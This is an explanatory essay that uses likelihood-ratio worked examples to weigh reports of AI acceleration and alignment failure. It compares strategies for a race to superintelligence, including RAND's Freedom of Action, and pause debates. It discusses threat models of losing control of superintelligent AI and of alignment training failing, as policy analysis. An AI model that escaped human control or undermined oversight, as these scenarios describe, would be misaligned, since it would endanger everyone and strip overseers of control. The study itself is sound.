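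## Weighing a new report of acceleration: a worked example

Readers can test their own beliefs too, by deciding before the next report appears how probable its findings would be if each reading were correct. The *likelihood ratio* makes this precise. It is the probability of a finding if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. It changes the odds between the two hypotheses like this:

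new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have pneumonia or a cold. If 90% of people with pneumonia cough and 80% of people with colds do, a cough has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raises the chance of pneumonia only from 50% to 53%. If 90% of people with pneumonia have a shadow on their chest X-ray and 3% of people with colds do, a shadow has a ratio of 30 and raises the chance to 97%. Both signs are equally common in pneumonia, but the shadow is better evidence because a cold rarely produces one.

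People who want to race to superintelligence expected AI progress to speed up, and so did people who think a race is suicidal. If both sides gave a report of acceleration a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the report gives nobody a reason to change sides. Each side may still feel more confident because its own prediction came true. The report is evidence against the view that progress would stall, so it can make both sides' views more probable without helping anyone choose between them.

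### Two reports and four outcomes

The two arguments differ on whether a lead is decisive and whether control keeps pace with ability, which gives four combinations. Giving each combination a 25% chance is not quite neutral, because the suicide-race reading covers both combinations in which control fails. It therefore starts at 50%, while the first-mover reading starts at 25%.

Now METR reports that time horizons are doubling faster. The reader thinks the report had a 50% chance of appearing if leads are decisive and a 30% chance if they are not, since a fast takeoff would make short leads more valuable. Multiplying each 25% prior by its likelihood gives 12.5%, 12.5%, 7.5% and 7.5%, which add up to 40%. Dividing each by 40% gives the new probabilities.

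The reader then sees a report that alignment training fails on the newest models. They give such a report a 20% chance if control keeps pace and a 60% chance if it does not. The last column shows the result if the report had instead found that the training works, with the likelihoods swapped to 60% and 20%.

| Outcome | At the start | After faster doubling | Then training fails | Or training works |
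|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead decisive, control keeps pace (first-mover) | 25% | 31% | 16% | 47% |
| Lead decisive, control fails (suicide-race) | 25% | 31% | 47% | 16% |
| Lead not decisive, control keeps pace (ordinary competition) | 25% | 19% | 9% | 28% |
| Lead not decisive, control fails (suicide-race) | 25% | 19% | 28% | 9% |

Faster doubling makes the first-mover reading slightly more likely and ordinary competition less likely. The suicide-race reading stays at 50%, because in this example the speed of progress is no evidence about control. The alignment report has a much larger effect, since the suicide-race reading rises to 75% if the training fails and falls to 25% if it works.

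The likelihoods are invented, and the 20% is the easiest to dispute. Developers often find faults in a new model and fix them some months later, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. Someone who thinks such failures are normal even when control is keeping pace might put the figure at 50%. The bad report would then lower the probability of the first-mover reading only from 31% to 28%. The report would be strong evidence only if it described a failure that developers rarely see when control is keeping pace, such as a fault that survives several serious attempts to fix it.

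#### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihoods works only if each report adds new evidence. Newsroom America's article about METR's time horizons contains the same measurements as METR's own report. A reader who starts at even odds that leads are decisive should move to 63% after the report of faster doubling. Updating separately on five articles about the same finding would wrongly raise that to 93%.

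Publication also affects the ratio. Suppose a company tracks ten measures of its research speed and publishes whichever looks most impressive. If each has an independent 20% chance of looking impressive by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. The company would probably have good news to publish even if its research had not sped up, so its announcement is weak evidence. A measure that METR or another evaluator chose in advance is more informative.

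### If speed makes control harder

So far the example has treated the two questions as independent. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that they are linked, because a fast takeoff both makes a short lead decisive and leaves less time for safety. To represent this link, suppose the reader starts with 35% on a decisive lead without control, 35% on ordinary competition and 15% on each of the other two combinations. Each question on its own still has even odds. The next table uses the same reports and likelihoods as before.

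| | First-mover, independent | First-mover, linked | Suicide-race, independent | Suicide-race, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| After faster doubling | 31% | 19% | 50% | 55% |
| Then training fails | 16% | 9% | 75% | 79% |
| Or training works | 47% | 30% | 25% | 29% |

With the link, faster doubling makes the suicide-race reading more likely even though nobody has measured alignment. Good news about alignment also raises the probability of the first-mover reading by less, because control now keeps pace mostly in cases of slow takeoff, where a lead is not decisive. Ordinary competition therefore ends at 41%.

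Two people can therefore accept the same report and the same likelihoods but draw different conclusions, because only one of them thinks loss of control is more likely when self-improvement is faster. A reader who isn't sure how strong that link is can work through the example with and without it and see whether the decision changes.

### What particular findings would favor

The next table applies the same reasoning to other findings. "Neither" means the finding doesn't support either reading, though it may still affect what a government should do.

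| Finding | Favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's advantage in ability grows over several releases | First-mover | Leads are more likely to be decisive |
| Rivals quickly match each new model | Neither | Leads are less likely to be decisive, and control may still fail |
| Automated researchers reliably find and fix faults nobody told them about | First-mover | Control is more likely to keep pace, though racing pays only if leads are also decisive |
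| Fixes for one model repeatedly fail on the next | Suicide-race | Control is more likely to fall behind |
| AI ability rises in sudden jumps | Both | Short leads matter more, and tests on weaker models reveal less |
| The speedup fades when the supply of new chips slows | Neither | Takeoff is more likely to be slow, with more time to catch up and to work on safety |
| Inspectors can verify limits on training | Neither | Control is no easier, but an agreement becomes more practical |

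A growing gap supports the first-mover reading only if the leader can turn better models into power. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a framework for working out how the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI develops. For a reader who sees no plausible way for the leader to use the gap to defeat a nuclear-armed rival, the gap should barely change the odds that leads are decisive (a likelihood ratio near 1).

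Rapid catch-up gives a leader less to gain from racing, but the table leaves out that it also gives the leader fewer months to work on safety before someone else reaches the same level. Someone who thinks control depends on those months should also treat catch-up as some evidence for the suicide-race reading.

A sudden jump can support a premise of each reading without supporting both readings equally. Suppose a jump has a 60% chance if leads are decisive and control fails, a 20% chance if neither is true, and a 40% chance if only one is true. If each of these four cases starts at 25%, seeing a jump leaves the first-mover reading at 25% and raises the suicide-race reading from 50% to 63%. The first-mover reading stays the same because the jump makes decisive leads more likely but control less likely, and in this example the two effects cancel.

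Verifiable limits affect whether rivals can cooperate, which the four outcomes don't cover. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, seeking strategic advantage, and a global moratorium. It finds that cooperation works best when timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking an advantage becomes more viable when timelines are short or alignment is moderately hard, especially if cooperation looks unlikely.

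On that analysis, a report of acceleration is a reason to seek an advantage, because it suggests a shorter timeline. But haste may make alignment harder. If so, the report also suggests that alignment will be harder, perhaps beyond the moderate difficulty at which seeking an advantage looks viable. Proof that inspectors could enforce limits would also weaken the case for seeking an advantage, by making cooperation more likely.

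### Deciding while the evidence is mixed

A government may have to act while all the outcomes are still plausible. It could race and lose control of its system, or it could hold back when it would have kept control, and let a rival gain decisive power. Suppose losing control costs 1, and wrongly holding back costs X. Racing is then the better bet when

X > chance of the suicide-race reading ÷ chance of the first-mover reading.

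In the independent example, racing is the better choice only if X exceeds 2 at the start, or 1.6 after faster doubling. After the bad alignment report, X has to exceed 4.8, meaning a rival's victory would have to be almost five times as bad as losing control. After the good report, it only has to exceed 0.53. These figures assume that holding back prevents the disaster and that racing prevents the rival's victory. If the rival would build the system anyway, and holding back averted only a quarter of the disasters, the threshold after the bad report would fall from 4.8 to 1.2. The threshold therefore depends heavily on what the rival does, as it does in the game-theoretic models.

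Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, would restrict this kind of calculation. Leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but they also have reason to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may put their own citizens first only within that limit. This rules out gambling with everyone's survival for an ordinary national advantage. The limit is harder to apply when a government fears permanent dictatorship, which could also be catastrophic and irreversible.

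#### When is it worth waiting?

Governments can also wait for better evidence. If X is 2, then after the report of faster doubling, racing has an expected loss of 0.5 and holding back 0.625, so racing is slightly better. But suppose results from an alignment test are due in a month, with a 40% chance of being bad, 40% good and 20% inconclusive. A bad result would make holding back the better choice. A government that decides after seeing the result has an expected loss of 0.325, which is 0.175 lower than if it races immediately.

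Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the country's lead. Waiting the month would use up a third of a three-month lead, but only a small part of a two-year lead. Waiting also makes little sense if no possible result would change the decision. A government with X at 10 would race even after the bad report, so it gains nothing by waiting for the test.

#### Actions that make sense either way

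Some measures are worth taking before anyone knows which reading is right. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible strategies for the United States and ends with several "no-regret steps" that a fuller strategy could build on.

Securing model weights is a good candidate for a measure useful to both sides. On the first-mover reading, theft of the weights could wipe out the lead. On the suicide-race reading, it would put a dangerous model in the hands of another developer, who might ignore any pause. Protecting research methods is less clearly useful to both sides. *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, describes humanity delaying superintelligence until 2040, publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Someone who wants that outcome should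 still object to stolen weights, but not to shared methods.

Verification is also useful under both readings. A ban on superintelligence needs inspectors, and so does the deal Aschenbrenner would offer China once the United States was far ahead. Inspections could also reveal a breakthrough early enough for other countries to respond. The race models suggest that inspections help more if they can show that a rival has stopped, not only how close it is to superintelligence.

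RAND recommends making society more resilient to AI as a way of competing. It argues that a durable strategy depends more on how people deploy AI than on how developers build it, and that firms and local governments can contribute alongside Washington. It models this approach on civil defense and the preparations against terrorism after 2001. Resilience would help against hacking or infrastructure failures under either reading, but it might not help much against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

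These measures are attractive because they are useful in more of the four outcomes than a decision to race or to stop, but none of them is strictly "no regret." Good security, for example, is expensive and slows researchers down. It can also leave a frightened rival with no way to interfere except by force.

### RAND's Freedom of Action strategy

In September 2026, RAND extended this approach to national strategy in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, which Anthropic's Jack Clark summarizes in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (2026). RAND argues that nobody yet knows which course is best, so the United States should invest now in keeping its options open. This strategy, which RAND calls *Freedom of Action*, aims to preserve the country's ability to gain a geopolitical advantage while making sure humanity survives the transition to superintelligence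 and keeps some say over its future.

RAND lists seven strategies the United States might eventually need:

- *Dominance*: lead AI development and suppress others.
- *Co-development*: build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China, with pooled computing power and shared governance.
- *Preparedness*: rely on voluntary commitments, phased deployment, independent evaluation and incident reports, and get better at absorbing AI accidents.
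- *Moratorium*: seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds.
- *Deterrence*: stop American frontier development above set thresholds, and prevent or even destroy foreign programs that go on.
- *Continuity of society*: if everything else fails, build scattered, self-sufficient settlements that can withstand AI attacks.
- *Acceleration*: let markets and rapid trial and error produce safety as a by-product of useful AI.

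Which of them is best depends on five uncertainties.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to justify its benefits? | Buy time and build defenses | The case for acceleration gets stronger |
| Can people and AI systems coexist stably? | Building advanced AI becomes more attractive | Restrain or suppress it, or protect civilization in other ways |
| Can people cooperate to restrain AI? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint requires more coercion |
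| Can one actor gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense if the United States can stay dominant | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can controls on technology suppress AI programs? | Deterrence becomes possible | Some actors can press ahead while others hold back |

A fast takeoff could mean both that the danger is close and that one actor can gain a decisive advantage. RAND's first answer would then be to buy time, while its fourth might be to act alone. The framework shows this conflict but does not resolve it. Coexistence also depends on more than whether a developer can control its own system, since a government could use an obedient superintelligence against everyone else.

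RAND proposes four lines of work to keep the seven options available. The first covers AI safety, tools that preserve human agency, and ways to share AI's benefits. The second would track advanced AI and computing power at home and abroad, develop verification technology, and build regulators' expertise. The other two would modernize national security institutions and help citizens, companies and officials respond, partly by preparing emergency plans.

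An earlier RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason for combining safety work with security. It argues that rivals need a stable enough security architecture before anyone can build a good human-AI ecosystem. RAND's *Research and Commentary* page adds that countries may have to build this architecture in advance, because AGI may not give them the time to adapt that nuclear strategists had.

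#### Objections to keeping every option open

The strategy's obvious drawback is its cost, which Clark expects to be high even if the money mainly preserves options. But he compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its headlights, seatbelts or brakes. Safety research and verification might well be worth the expense even if the United States never used most of the seven strategies.

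A harder problem is that preserving one option can rule out another. To preserve dominance, the United States has to stay ahead by continuing to build more capable AI, but better algorithms make a moratorium harder to verify. A government can fund preparations for both, but it cannot keep both equally feasible for long.

Freedom of action can also make American promises less believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (February 2026) warned that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if American AI development seemed threatening enough, even if the feared shift in power was technically impossible. They suggest that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Such a promise is convincing only if it would be hard to break. If dominance remains one of Washington's options, Beijing may treat the promise as temporary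 and see preparations for all seven strategies as preparations for dominance.

Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), seeks to avoid choosing between racing and restriction. It focuses on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes. It also aims to preserve leaders' long-term options through a more resilient AI ecosystem and better defenses against AI-enabled attacks. This strategy may look less threatening to China because its stated aim is not geopolitical advantage. However, a country that only prepares to ride out the transition may have little influence over whether someone builds an uncontrollable system.

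Similar disagreements have arisen over what companies should do. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports working for a global pause while preparing for its failure. His fallback is for the leading companies that care about alignment to stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would use the time for alignment research with very advanced AI, then release superintelligence just before a less careful rival would. He opposes "SURA", his abbreviation for stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, because he thinks it would give up this fallback while making a pause little or no more likely.

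*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), on the website of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that the fallback is equivalent to an openly nationalist race. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate a dangerous technology to gain room to act well later. This is a fair criticism of how the plan would look from outside and of what it asks companies to do before they pause. But a company that spent its lead on safety would behave differently from one that spent it on dominance, although nobody can observe the difference until the lead exists.

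The lead might also be too short to use. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) estimates that Anthropic would have less than a month to spend on alignment before competitors caught up. The option to use a lead for safety is therefore worth little to a company that has to use it alone. The American companies' joint lead over China is probably longer, so the fallback has a better chance if they pause together.

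RAND's strategy therefore needs conditions for giving options up. Without them, "keeping options open" could become a reason to continue the government's current policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that could help. RAND gives participants an imagined AGI crisis that also signals where AI is heading, and a simulated national security advisor leads them through what it means. Officials could use such an exercise to write down which findings would make them abandon dominance and which would make them abandon a moratorium, before a real report puts them under pressure to decide.
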